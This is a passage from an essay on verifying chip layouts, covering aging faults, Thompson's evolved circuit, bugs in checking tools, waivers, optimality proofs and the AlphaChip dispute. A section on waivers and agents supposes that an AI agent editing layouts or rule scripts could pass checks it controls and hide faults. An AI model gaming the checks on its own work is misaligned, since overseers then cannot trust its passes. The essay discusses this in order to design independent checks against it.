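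Chips also change with use. Transistors gradually slow down, and current can move metal atoms along a thin wire until the wire breaks. In the earlier timing example, the path to the memory had 0.02 ns of slack in the slow corner before the memory moved. The gates and the flip-flop accounted for 0.585 ns of the path's delay. If ten years of use slowed them by 5%, they would take another 0.029 ns, and the signal would arrive about 0.01 ns late.

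Engineers allow for aging with extra margin or with delay tables for aged transistors, and they check that no wire carries too much current. These calculations depend on assumptions about how hot the chip will get and how many hours a day it will run. A chip that stays within those assumptions in an office computer may age faster near a car engine.

Intel's mistake in a single transistor led to an expensive failure of this kind. On 31 January 2011, the company announced a recall of Cougar Point, a support chip for its new Sandy Bridge processors (Burt, 2011, *Intel Chipset Design Flaw for 'Sandy Bridge' Chips Will Cost Time, Money*). The transistor was in the circuit that supplied a clock to four of the chip's six disk-drive ports. According to AnandTech's *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug*, which draws on a conversation with Intel, the transistor had very thin gate insulation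 so that a low voltage could switch it. Intel had applied too high a voltage, which made the transistor leak more current than expected, and the leak could grow over time.

The ports on Intel's Cougar Point chipset worked at first, but the connection to a drive could get worse until the computer no longer recognised the drive. Intel expected this to affect about 5% of systems over three years, and estimated the cost of repairs and replacements at $700 million. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Identifies Cougar Point Chipset Error, Halts Shipments* reports that the chipset had passed Intel's own validation, and that the fault appeared only in more strenuous tests by computer manufacturers.

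DRC and LVS would not normally catch such a mistake. The transistor's shapes can be legal, and its connections can match the netlist, even if the netlist connects it to the wrong voltage. Many companies now also run electrical rule checks, which trace each supply voltage through the circuit and report transistors that receive more than they can withstand. As with hotspots, engineers usually add such a check after they learn of the kind of failure it detects.

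### Thompson's evolved circuit

Signoff models leave out a lot of physics, but they still predict the behaviour of most digital circuits well because designers keep to circuits that the models cover. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex let a program search for a circuit without this restriction. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the task, which was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

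The program configured 100 logic cells in one corner of an FPGA, using a string of 1,800 bits to set their functions and connections. It began with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones at two frequencies and measured the output voltage. The score depended on the difference between the average voltages for the two frequencies. The program then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly changing strings, favoring those that had scored well. Each circuit took about five seconds to test, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

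The circuit had no clock or external parts to time the tones. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. According to Thompson, many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions. But by about generation 4,100, the best circuit appeared to do it perfectly.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson then traced every connection back from the output. Only about half of the cells and wires could affect it through the normal wiring. Thompson next held as many cells as possible at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour. Some of the cells that had to stay active had no wired path to the output. They must have influenced their neighbours in some other way, probably through a very local physical interaction.

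Digital design tools cannot represent such an effect. A synthesis tool would delete the unconnected cells as useless. Static timing analysis would also fail, because signals in Thompson's circuit run around loops without flip-flops, which leaves no order in which to calculate arrival times. Even the connected gates did not behave as logic gates. Thompson describes them as groups of transistors with continuously varying voltages, and says digital designers have to avoid many of these arrangements to keep the digital model valid.

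The experiment also shows why a check should use only the design and the specification. The result of Thompson's test depended on both the 1,800 bits and the particular piece of silicon they were loaded onto, so a good score was evidence about that corner of that chip. The same bits might behave differently on another chip of the same type, because no two chips have exactly the same transistors.

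A macro placer has much less freedom than Thompson's program. It can't invent a gate or connect two wires, and it places memories and standard cells whose behaviour the suppliers have already measured or simulated. The conventional tools that finish the layout also use only circuits that the timing model covers.

### Bugs in synthesis and checking tools

The third premise is that the check is sound. Signoff tools are large commercial programs, and researchers have found unsound results in related tools by fuzzing them, which means giving them large numbers of random inputs. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial equivalence checkers. These compare a hardware description with a program in SystemC, a form of C++ for describing hardware, so engineers use them earlier than the checkers that compare the description with the final netlist.

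The testing tool Equifuzz generates small SystemC programs with no inputs, each of which should output the same number every time it runs. It runs a program to get the number, then uses the checker to test whether the program is equivalent to a circuit that simply outputs that number. Any result other than "equivalent" suggests a bug.

In one case, the program stored −1 in ten bits, two of them after the binary point, which gives 1111111100. It then converted this to an eight-bit whole number. The correct conversion drops the two bits after the point and leaves 11111111, which is 255. The checker instead used the lowest eight bits of the stored number, 11111100, and accepted 252 as the result.

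Equifuzz can find only wrong rejections, because every pair of circuits it generates is equivalent. But when a checker rejects a correct result, it also reports the value it treats as correct. The researchers put that value into a second circuit and ran the check again. The checker then accepted the wrong circuit, a much more serious error because it could let a faulty design through.

They found 16 bugs in the three checkers. Nine of these made a checker wrongly report equivalence, though in three of the nine the SystemC program was itself invalid. The vendors had confirmed seven of the nine by the time of publication. Donaldson (2026) says in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the vendors have since confirmed and fixed the bugs.

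Other researchers have fuzzed the synthesis tools that produce netlists for FPGAs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, added or removed logic in parts of hardware descriptions that had no effect on the output. These changes should not change the result, so they compared the circuits that the tools produced from the original and changed versions. In five months they reported 15 bugs, and the developers confirmed nine as new. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) reports 18 more in three months, in simulation tools as well as synthesis tools.

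Equivalence checking should catch most of the errors that synthesis bugs cause. Bugs in simulators and equivalence checkers are more worrying because they affect the tools that should find those errors. Pardalos and colleagues add that these bugs are hard to notice because users who see an odd result tend to suspect their own code first. An attacker could also use such a bug to hide malicious logic.

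Engineers reply that vendors test their tools heavily and fix reported bugs. *Automatic Test Case Generation for Jasper App HDL Compiler* (2025) describes two random testing systems for part of a commercial verification tool. Different checks also overlap, so a logic error that an equivalence checker misses may still show up in simulation. Donaldson has spent years finding such tool bugs, yet is not fully convinced that they pose much danger in practice. Certificates like those SAT solvers produce would reduce the risk further.

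Every bug that Equifuzz found came from a combination of language features. The developers' own tests cover individual features well, so a design in a familiar style is less likely to trigger a bug than an unusual one.

### Waivers and access to the checks

The last premise is that the maker can't alter the check or the specification. On real projects, the people who design a chip also decide how to treat some of the errors the tools report. They can issue a waiver, which is a recorded decision to accept a violation. Waivers can be legitimate. Memory cells, for instance, often break the ordinary spacing rules because the foundry has tested that exact arrangement and knows it can be printed.

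A waiver that covers too much can hide new violations. Suppose the foundry accepts a 36 nm gap at one place where the rule requires 40 nm. If the engineers waive only those exact shapes at that position, the next report will still show a new 30 nm gap nearby, but if they switch off the rule for the whole block, it won't. Some processes, including SkyWater's, also exempt areas that carry a special marker, and whoever draws the layout can draw the marker too.

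Timing exceptions pose a similar problem, since the design team writes them and a wrong one can hide a late path. Chandu Challapalli, a senior director at Siemens EDA, argues in a company podcast that engineers should verify timing constraints in their own right.

Companies usually have a second engineer review each waiver and exception. Foundries also commonly run their own DRC on the file they receive, which protects against a design team that has altered its copy of the rules. The foundry can't check timing in the same way because it doesn't know which clock rates the customer needs or which paths really are false.

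AI agents now have similar access to the tools. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, agents could inspect a layout, edit its shapes and rerun signoff DRC. *Rule2DRC* (2026) tests whether agents can write the checking scripts from rules written in ordinary language. It compares each script's results with the known answers for a set of legal and illegal layouts. It also has a language model generate new layouts on which competing scripts are likely to give different results.

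Companies are also starting to use agents for larger parts of the work. In September 2026, Synopsys presented a platform of seven specialised agents for developing chips autonomously and planned to release it generally by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 2026 survey's participants used AI in verification beyond pilot projects. That figure includes older machine-learning and optimisation methods, and only 9.0% described AI as broadly integrated across their verification work.

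If one agent draws a layout, writes the rule script and approves the waivers, a pass is little more than the agent's own opinion of its work. Donaldson makes a related point about software. A proof checker will reject an AI's wrong proof but can't detect a mistake in the statement being proved, so people have to review that statement with special care.

The remedy is the same as for human designers. The agent can run the checks freely while it works, but the final run should use a clean copy of the tools, rules and constraints that the agent can't edit, much as in the timing and analog-layout benchmarks. Someone else should then compare the waivers and exceptions with the last approved list.

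### Unusual layouts from opaque makers

All of these gaps can exist even when the layout method is not opaque. Cougar Point was a conventional product with an ordinary mistake, and human engineers write most of the wrong timing exceptions. But a learned placer could make such failures more likely if its layouts differ from the ones people developed the rules and tools for.

A library of bad patterns comes from earlier layouts, so it may lack bad patterns that appear in an unusual layout. An old mistake in the timing constraints can remain harmless until a placer puts a memory somewhere new. Equifuzz's results suggest that unusual inputs are more likely to expose bugs in a checker, although its tests used random programs, not layouts. Thompson's experiment shows that a search with enough freedom can find solutions that depend on effects outside the usual model, even when nobody intended it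 to.

Human experts may also satisfy requirements that nobody has written down. An experienced engineer might keep a sensitive analog circuit away from a busy memory out of habit. If neither the proxy cost nor the specification includes this separation, a learned placer could put the two side by side and the layout could still pass every check. Engineers usually solve this by writing the requirement down, for example as an area that must stay free of memories, but someone first has to notice that it is missing.

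On the other hand, a macro placer has little influence on the small shapes where most hotspots occur, since it doesn't draw them. AlphaChip's training also uses only the proxy cost, not signoff results, so it doesn't reward the network for finding gaps in signoff. According to Goldie, four generations of Google's TPU contain AlphaChip layouts. This suggests that such layouts don't fail unusually often, but the evidence is weak because nobody seems to have published a comparison of respin rates for learned and conventional placers.

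The risk probably depends more on what a maker can change, and on what guides its search, than on whether anyone can explain its choices:

| Maker | What it can change | What guides it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | Macro positions | Proxy cost |
| AlphaChip | Macro positions | Proxy cost |
| Agents in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues | Shapes in the layout | Signoff DRC results |
| Thompson's program | Functions and connections of FPGA cells | Measurements on a real chip |

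Neither annealing nor AlphaChip edits the fine geometry or retries when DRC reports an error, so AlphaChip should not be much more likely than annealing to exploit a gap in signoff. An AI agent that edits shapes until DRC passes does both, so it deserves more caution. If the rules miss a certain kind of hotspot, such an agent could create one while fixing something else, and DRC would still pass.

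Engineers can look for unusual geometry directly by comparing the small patterns in a new layout with those in chips the foundry has already manufactured. They can then simulate how any new patterns would print.

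## Better, good enough and optimal

Even a signoff with none of these gaps would show only that a layout meets its requirements. People who develop or sell placers usually want to claim more, for instance that their layouts use less power than a competitor's. Signoff doesn't provide evidence for such claims, and the evidence they need depends on the exact claim.

### Four claims about one layout

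Let d be a finished layout and f(d) some measure of it for which lower is better, such as power. There are four claims that people often mix up:

| Claim | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It meets a threshold | f(d) ≤ t | The block uses at most 850 mW |
| It has a measured quality | f(d) = q | The block uses 832 mW |
| It beats a named rival | f(d) < f(e) | The block uses less power than our engineers' layout e |
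| It is the best possible | f(d) ≤ f(x) for every valid layout x | No layout of this block uses less power |

A sound check of the layout establishes that it meets a threshold. Signoff works this way.

Measuring a quality takes the same calculation, but people also have to agree on how to do it. Power depends on how often the gates switch, so a figure of 832 mW means little without the workload, voltage and temperature. Two careful teams could report different figures for the same layout if they assumed different conditions.

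To show that one layout is better than another, both must be measured with the same netlist, outline, clock target and later tools. If one team used a newer router, its layout's lower power may be due to the router rather than the macro positions. Layout tools can also give different results after a tiny change to their input, so a 1% advantage may be luck. Even a fair comparison shows only that one layout is better than the other, and both may be bad.

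A layout d is the best possible only if no valid layout is better, including those nobody has drawn. Measuring d cannot establish this, and neither can showing that d is better than a list of other layouts.

### Turning quality into a requirement

Speed is a quality, but a layout either has or lacks the property "slack is at least zero at 1 GHz". The layout in the timing example failed this check after the memory moved, but it would have passed at 950 MHz.

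Any measure can become a requirement once someone sets a limit. Some limits have a firm basis. A video chip that must finish 60 frames a second is useless if it finishes only 50. Other limits are closer to goals, such as a clock rate 10% above last year's product. Engineers therefore partly choose what counts as correctness and what counts as quality, and the check works equally well for any limit they set.

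Engineers can also use a threshold to check whether one layout uses less power than another. If the rival layout uses 832 mW, they can require less than 832 mW, and any layout that passes beats the rival, provided they measure both the same way. They could check for optimality like this too if they knew the lowest possible power, but no one does.

A threshold hides differences between layouts that pass. A layout with 0.001 ns of slack and one with 0.2 ns both meet timing, but the second has much more room for a late design change.

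### Two layouts with no overall winner

Power, speed and area often conflict. Cheng and colleagues took macro placements of Ariane through the same commercial tools in a 45 nm process, with a target clock period of 1.3 ns. These are the results for simulated annealing and for a human expert:

| Measure | Annealing | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-cell area (µm²) | 247,777 | 249,034 |
| Total wire (m) | 3.98 | 4.68 |
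| Power (mW) | 827 | 832 |
| Worst slack, WNS (ns) | −0.126 | −0.088 |
| Total negative slack, TNS (ns) | −116.8 | −46.8 |

The annealing layout uses 15% less wire and slightly less area and power than the human layout, but its timing is worse. Neither layout meets the timing target, but with a slower clock the human layout could run at about 720 MHz and the annealing layout at about 701 MHz.

One layout dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Neither layout dominates here. The human layout suits a customer who cares most about speed, and the other suits one who cares most about power, though the difference in power is tiny. We could rank them with a weighted sum, as in the proxy cost, but someone would have to choose the weights. Until then, there may be no single best layout, only a set of layouts that no other layout dominates.

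The conflict between measures can be much sharper. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared seven placers on another version of Ariane. AutoDMP, an analytical placer, gave the lowest area and power but the worst timing, while MaskPlace gave the highest area and power and the best timing. AutoDMP's worst path was late by 2.8 times as much as MaskPlace's. This happened because the timing-repair step had added fewer buffers to AutoDMP's layout, which saved area and power but left some paths slow.

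### Four blocks in a row

Even with a single agreed measure, optimality is much harder to check than a threshold, because an optimal layout must be at least as good as every alternative. A training run of AlphaChip tries only about 100,000 of the roughly 10^388 arrangements of Ariane's macros. Finding a better layout would disprove a claim of optimality, but the claim could still be false however many worse layouts we found.

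A lower bound can show that a layout is optimal without comparing it with every other layout. It is a proven value that no layout's cost can fall below, so a layout whose cost equals it is optimal.

For example, take four blocks, A, B, C and D, that connect in a ring: A to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A. We have to place them in a row, one unit apart, so that the total length of the connections is as small as possible. There are 24 orders, but because of the ring's symmetry, each has the same total as one of these three:

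| Order | A–B | B–C | C–D | D–A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| A B D C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| A C B D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

So a total of 6 is achievable. Instead of trying every order to see whether a shorter total is possible, we can look for a lower bound. There are four connections, each with a length of at least 1, so the total is at least 4. This leaves open whether some order has a total of 4 or 5.

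A better bound comes from the gaps between neighbouring positions. A row of four blocks has three gaps, and the total length is the number of connections that cross each gap, added up over all three. If we follow the ring from a block on the left of a gap, we have to cross the gap to visit the blocks on the right, then cross it again to get back. Each gap therefore has at least two crossings, and the total is at least 3 × 2 = 6. The order A B C D achieves 6, so it is optimal.

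With four blocks, this argument saves little work. But a ring of 100 blocks has about 10^158 orders, and the argument covers all of them. There are 99 gaps with at least two crossings each, so the total length is at least 198. Placing the blocks in ring order gives 99 connections of length 1 and one of length 99, which is exactly 198. The argument does not depend on how anyone found that order.

A lower bound that is less than the best known length still limits how far a layout can be from optimal. If we had only the bound of 4, we would know that the order A B C D is at most 50% longer than the best one.

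### An optimal tour of 85,900 points

Optimality can be verified for some problems of realistic size, and one of the best examples comes from chip design. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list. *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes a case with 85,900 "cities" that arose in a chip application at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. The shortest tour is 142,382,641 units long.

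*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a certificate that the tour is optimal. The certificate proves a lower bound on tour length by a method that resembles the ring argument.

In a small example, four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of 10, and each is the center of a circle of radius 5. Every tour must travel at least 5 from the edge of each circle to its city and at least 5 back out. The circles touch but don't overlap, so these distances add up to at least 40. The tour around the edge of the square is 40 long, so it is optimal.

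The certificate contains numbers that work like these radii, and weights for 18,312 other conditions that every tour must satisfy. Of these conditions, 2,027 are instances of the rule from the ring, that a tour must cross the boundary of any group of cities at least twice. Together, the numbers and weights give a lower bound of about 142,381,678, which is within 0.0007% of the tour's length.

The certificate closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. A closed tour crosses the boundary of any group an even number of times, so it crosses either exactly twice or at least four times. Each case adds one of these two facts to the conditions, which raises its bound. After enough splits, every case has a bound above 142,382,640. Since all the distances are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641.

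Finding this proof took the equivalent of over 136 years on one processor. According to *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*, the calculation ran on two groups of computers between February 2005 and April 2006, whenever they were otherwise free. Checking the certificate took about 569 hours on the same kind of processor, about 1/2,100 as long. Nearly all of that time was spent confirming 826 unusual conditions that matched no known type. The bounds for the final cases took 70 seconds.

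The checker is 6,646 lines of C. It confirms the 826 unusual conditions with a built-in solver for small travelling salesman problems. It doesn't use a linear-programming solver, the kind of software that calculated the bounds in the original search, so its users don't have to trust one. Rounding can make the bounds from ordinary solvers slightly wrong, but the checker avoids this by adding and subtracting its stored numbers exactly.

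LKH, a heuristic program that does not guarantee finding the shortest tour, first found the tour. The tour was optimal, but nobody could tell that from LKH's output, and the proof came from different software.

### Why macro placement has no such certificate

NP-hardness is the usual explanation for why it is difficult to prove a macro placement optimal, but it can't fully explain this, because the travelling salesman problem is also NP-hard and some of its solutions have been proven optimal. Unless P = NP, which most theorists doubt, no method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular solution is optimal.

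Placement is hard even to approximate, though. Kahng and Reda (2006), in *Zero-Change Netlist Transformations*, cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a total wirelength within any constant factor of the optimum. So no fast placer can guarantee a wirelength within 10% of the best on every netlist, or even within ten times the best. By contrast, for tours with straight-line distances, a fast method from the 1970s guarantees a length of at most 1.5 times the optimum.

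Lower bounds for wirelength tend to be far too low. Suppose each cell fills one square of a grid, and one cell has separate wires to 12 others. Counting every wire as length 1 gives a bound of 12. But only four squares are at distance 1 and eight are at distance 2, so the wires must total at least 4 + 16 = 20. Each of those 12 cells is also wired to other cells that would need the same squares to be close to it, and these conflicts spread through the whole netlist. Nobody has a good way to add them up for a hundred thousand cells.

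Kahng and Reda call lower bounds one of the least studied issues in placement. They tried applying an early method, developed by W. E. Donath for random networks, to newer placers and larger netlists. The results were extremely far above the bound, and they suspected that the bound was loose. If a layout has a wirelength of 100 and the bound is 20, the bound doesn't show whether the layout is terrible or optimal.

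**The objective has no formula.** A tour's length is a sum of distances, so it is possible to reason about all tours at once, but final PPA is whatever the commercial tools report at the end of the flow. To prove that no macro placement would give lower power, someone would have to predict the tools' output for every possible placement. A new version of the router could also change which placement is best.

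A certificate for a simpler measure wouldn't solve this. In the comparison that included AutoDMP and MaskPlace, Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between early estimates and the results of the finished layouts, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Half-perimeter wirelength had a correlation of 0.92 with the final length of the wires, but only 0.57 with power and −0.02 with worst slack. A placement with provably minimal wirelength would probably have short wires after routing, but we would know almost nothing about its speed.

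### Benchmarks with a known optimum

Researchers can still measure how far placers are from the optimum by constructing netlists whose shortest possible wirelength they know in advance. In *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms*, Chang, Cong and Xie started with the placement and built the netlist from it. They put equal-sized modules on a nearly square grid, then added nets one at a time, each connecting modules in the most compact rectangle that could hold them. A net with two modules has a length of 1, and a net with three or four has a length of 2.

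Counting each connection at its shortest possible length gave too low a bound for the ring. The same bound is exact for these netlists, because every net has its shortest possible length. The researchers' small example has nine modules, with six two-module nets of length 1, two three-module nets of length 2 and two four-module nets of length 2, so the best total is 6 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 14. The researchers then gave a placer only the netlist, without the positions, and compared its wirelength with the optimum.

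To make the netlists more realistic, they copied the number of modules and the mix of net sizes from 18 IBM circuits, which had about 12,500 to 210,000 modules each. They tested three academic placers and one from Cadence. Average wirelengths ranged from 1.46 to 2.38 times the optimum, depending on the placer, and each placer's worst result was between 1.66 and 2.53 times the optimum.

The results got worse on netlists ten times as large. The Cadence placer's average rose only from 1.84 to 1.88, but mPL's rose from 1.46 to 1.71, though it had been the best placer on the smaller netlists. Each average includes only the netlists that the placer could finish, and mPL could finish half.

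These figures are weak evidence about real circuits because the netlists are artificial. All the modules are the same size, so there are no macros. In the optimal placement, every net connects immediate neighbours, while real circuits have some signals that cross the whole block. Chang and colleagues warn that a placer that does well on these netlists may not do well on real ones. Some placers may also have made wires longer to make routing easier, which the benchmark doesn't reward. The placers are now more than 20 years old, so the ratios don't apply to current tools.

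Later benchmarks dealt with some of these objections. *Locality and Utilization in Placement Suboptimality* (Cong, Romesis and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of netlists with known optimal placements, one with long-distance nets and the other with empty space and modules of very different sizes. But the known optimum in this kind of benchmark is for wirelength, not PPA. The essay *Advancing Placement* still lists measuring progress towards optimality as a likely topic of future placement research.

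### Testing a placer against its own results

Another approach starts from a real netlist whose optimum nobody knows. In *Quantified Suboptimality of VLSI Layout Heuristics*, Hagen, Huang and Kahng made larger netlists out of copies of a smaller one. The best layout of a doubled netlist has at most twice the wirelength of the best layout of the original, because the original layout can be used twice. If a placer's wirelength more than doubles, its result is worse than two copies of the layout it produced for the original.

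Cheng and colleagues call the resulting measure scaling suboptimality. If W₁ is the wirelength a placer achieves on the original netlist and W_k its wirelength on a netlist k times as large, then:

α(k) = W_k / (k × W₁) − 1

Suppose a placer uses 100 units of wire for the original netlist and 412 for one four times as large. Then α(4) is 412/400 − 1 = 0.03. Four copies of the original layout would use only 400 units, so the new layout uses at least 3% more wire than the best one.

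Cheng and colleagues applied this to Google's public version of Ariane, with 133 macros, and to versions with 266 and 532. For the largest version, α(4) was 0.064 for annealing, 0.028 for human layouts and −0.022 for RePlAce. The wires in the annealing layout were therefore at least 6.4% longer than the optimum for that netlist. RePlAce's negative value means that its layout was better than four copies of its smaller one.

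A placer can have a low α and still produce poor layouts. Suppose the best wirelength is 100 for the original and 400 for the larger version, and a placer produces 150 and 600. Its α(4) is zero, although its wirelength is 50% above the best in both cases. α also doesn't rank placers by quality. AlphaChip's α was 0.037, lower than annealing's, but annealing's layouts had shorter wires.

Kahng and Reda proposed a related test that keeps the number of cells the same. They take a placer's layout and change the netlist so that this layout keeps its wirelength and no other layout gets shorter. One such change connects a net to a cell that already lies inside the net's rectangle. The net in an earlier example, with points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), has a length of 7. Connecting it to a cell at (1, 2) leaves the length at 7, and in any other layout the extra connection cannot make the net shorter.

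They then run the placer again on the new netlist. If the wirelength was 1,000 before and is 1,050 now, the placer is at least 50 units above the optimum for the new netlist, because its old layout would still give 1,000. Kahng and Reda point out that this is probably weak evidence of how close the placer came to the optimum on the original netlist.

Each of these tests can prove that a placer missed the optimum by at least some amount, but only those run on netlists with a known optimum can show that it came close.

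### The Unique Games proof and placement

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been one of the main open questions about how well fast methods can approximate an optimum. The proof mostly leaves open how close a placer can get to an optimal layout.

A unique game consists of variables and constraints. Each constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. One can easily tell whether all the constraints can hold at once by choosing a value for one variable and following the consequences. The theorem is about games where the constraints can't quite all hold. For instance, with enough possible values per variable, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some choice satisfies at least 99% of the constraints from games in which no choice satisfies more than 1%. *What the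 Machine Invented* (2026) reports a formal proof of the full statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the theorem implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists direct proofs for several of these problems, such as finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. A fast method can find a set at most twice as large as necessary, but no fast method can guarantee any fixed factor below two unless P = NP.

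The problems closest to placement are not on that list. One is Balanced Separator, which divides a network into two parts of similar size while cutting as few connections as possible. Some placers repeatedly divide the netlist in much this way. *The Complexity of Approximating Vertex Expansion* (2013) says that the Unique Games Conjecture was not known to imply hardness for this problem. Another is the problem from the ring example, placing connected blocks in a row so that the total length of the connections is as small as possible. *Reductions Between Expansion Problems* (2010) shows that if a different conjecture, the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, is true, this problem is hard to approximate within any constant factor.

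That hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture. The converse was still open according to *Lecture 3*, notes from a University of Washington course. The October proof therefore doesn't by itself establish the hardness of either problem. But the same release includes a separate paper on the hardness of uniform sparsest cut, which is closely related to Balanced Separator.

The result that Kahng and Reda cite already rules out any constant-factor guarantee for placement in its general form unless P = NP, so the Unique Games proof adds little. Later that month, OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve some problems. The disproof would not remove the limit on placement either, because it would not establish that P = NP, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026)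 explains.

Hardness results also concern the worst possible netlists, so they don't show whether a particular layout of Ariane is 1% or 50% above the optimum. The travelling salesman problem is hard too, but that didn't prevent a proof of optimality for those 85,900 cities.

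## The AlphaChip dispute as a dispute about quality

Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip produced floorplans in under six hours that were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", and that it got better results than simulated annealing and RePlAce. Signoff checks whether a layout works, so it can't confirm claims about how that layout compares with other layouts. The dispute has therefore been mostly about which rival methods to test, how to run them and what to measure.

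The main evidence in the *Nature* paper was a comparison on five blocks of Google's TPU. The network was pre-trained for 48 hours on 20 other TPU blocks before it placed these five. *That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply to critics by three of the *Nature* authors (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), describes this pre-training as the method's key advantage. Google has not released the TPU blocks, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

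### Stronger rivals

In 2022, another group of researchers at Google, with some outside co-authors, wrote a manuscript called "Stronger Baselines". They argued that the *Nature* authors had used weak versions of two baselines, the existing methods that a new one has to beat. Markov (2024) reports in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the group gave the annealing program two more kinds of move, a better starting arrangement and as much computing time as AlphaChip. They also ran RePlAce on individual standard cells, as its developers intended, whereas the *Nature* authors had given it clusters of cells, which are hard to pack without overlaps.

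The group tested 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. When both methods optimized the same objective, the improved annealing usually gave better results than AlphaChip in less time, and pre-training made little difference.

Goldie and colleagues reject these results. They say an internal Google committee reviewed the manuscript and concluded that its experiments did not support its claims. They also gave the committee short scripts that produced much better AlphaChip results, which beat the stronger annealing. Outsiders can't check either side's results on the TPU blocks.

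The IBM circuits are public, however, and *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested all three methods on them. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip on all 17 circuits and shorter wires on 16. RePlAce had the lowest proxy cost on every circuit. The proxy cost averaged 2.43 for AlphaChip, 2.13 for annealing and 1.46 for RePlAce. The circuits date from 2004 or earlier, and AlphaChip was not pre-trained, so the results are better evidence about the baselines than about AlphaChip at its best.

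In Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, the placement researcher Patrick Madden says RePlAce is 30 to 35% better than AlphaChip on wiring. Madden took the AlphaChip figures from Cheng and Kahng, so his comparison is not a separate test.

None of the main parties is neutral. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own work, and Kahng is a co-author of RePlAce. Markov co-wrote "Stronger Baselines" and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Goldie and colleagues say his critique disclosed neither fact. ACM, which published the critique, has since added a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures.

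### The 2023 comparison and Google's objections

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues also wanted a comparison on modern designs that other researchers could use, so they chose Ariane and two larger open designs, BlackParrot with 220 macros and MemPool Group with 324. They placed each design in a 45 nm and a 12 nm process, giving six cases, and ran every macro placement through the same commercial tools up to and including routing. Annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in five cases and had a lower proxy cost in four, while AlphaChip had better total negative slack (TNS) in four. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the two larger designs.

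Goldie and colleagues object that this did not test the published method because it left out pre-training. They compare the omission to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go program, before it has seen a game. In their own experiment on Ariane, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one could produce in six.

They also say that training was too short. Of the four cases with published training curves, two had become unstable and the other two were still improving when training stopped. AlphaChip also had far fewer collectors, which are programs that place macros in parallel and supply the results for training.

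Their last major objection concerns the manufacturing processes. Below 10 nm, factories often print one layer in several passes, which causes routing congestion at lower densities. A proxy cost with weights suited to a 7 nm chip may therefore work poorly for a 45 nm chip.

In an updated assessment, which the journal IEEE TCAD accepted in December 2025 after two rounds of review, Cheng and colleagues changed their set-up in response:

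| | *Nature*, 2021 | 2023 test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released network, plus their own pre-training |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Rounds of training | Not comparable | 200 | 400 |
| Processes | 7 nm or below | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Cheng and colleagues still used half as many GPUs as Google. They argue that this doesn't matter, because they used the same amount of data per training step and Google's engineers had recommended an eight-GPU set-up in a 2022 paper. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that more GPUs give better layouts, but its largest test used eight, so it doesn't show whether 16 would have done better. More collectors mainly speed up training, according to the paper, and Cheng and colleagues allowed extra time.

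### The starting positions

Another argument was over whether AlphaChip depended on positions from a commercial tool. When its code groups standard cells into clusters, it uses a rough initial placement of all the components, which the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues replaced this placement with a useless one that put every component at a single point. AlphaChip's layouts needed 7 to 10% less wire with the commercial tool's positions than with these. Markov took this as evidence that the *Nature* results depended on an undisclosed step.

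Goldie and colleagues reply that stacking everything at one point produces absurd clusters, and that AlphaChip works just as well without the initial placement. On one TPU block, the wirelength was 5,176 with the initial placement and 5,133 without it (the units are not stated), and TNS was almost the same. The test also appears in the addendum that *Nature* published in September 2024, after its editors investigated the paper and decided that little needed correcting. A reader's comment under the article in *Communications of the ACM* points out that the block was small and sparse, so almost any arrangement might have done well.

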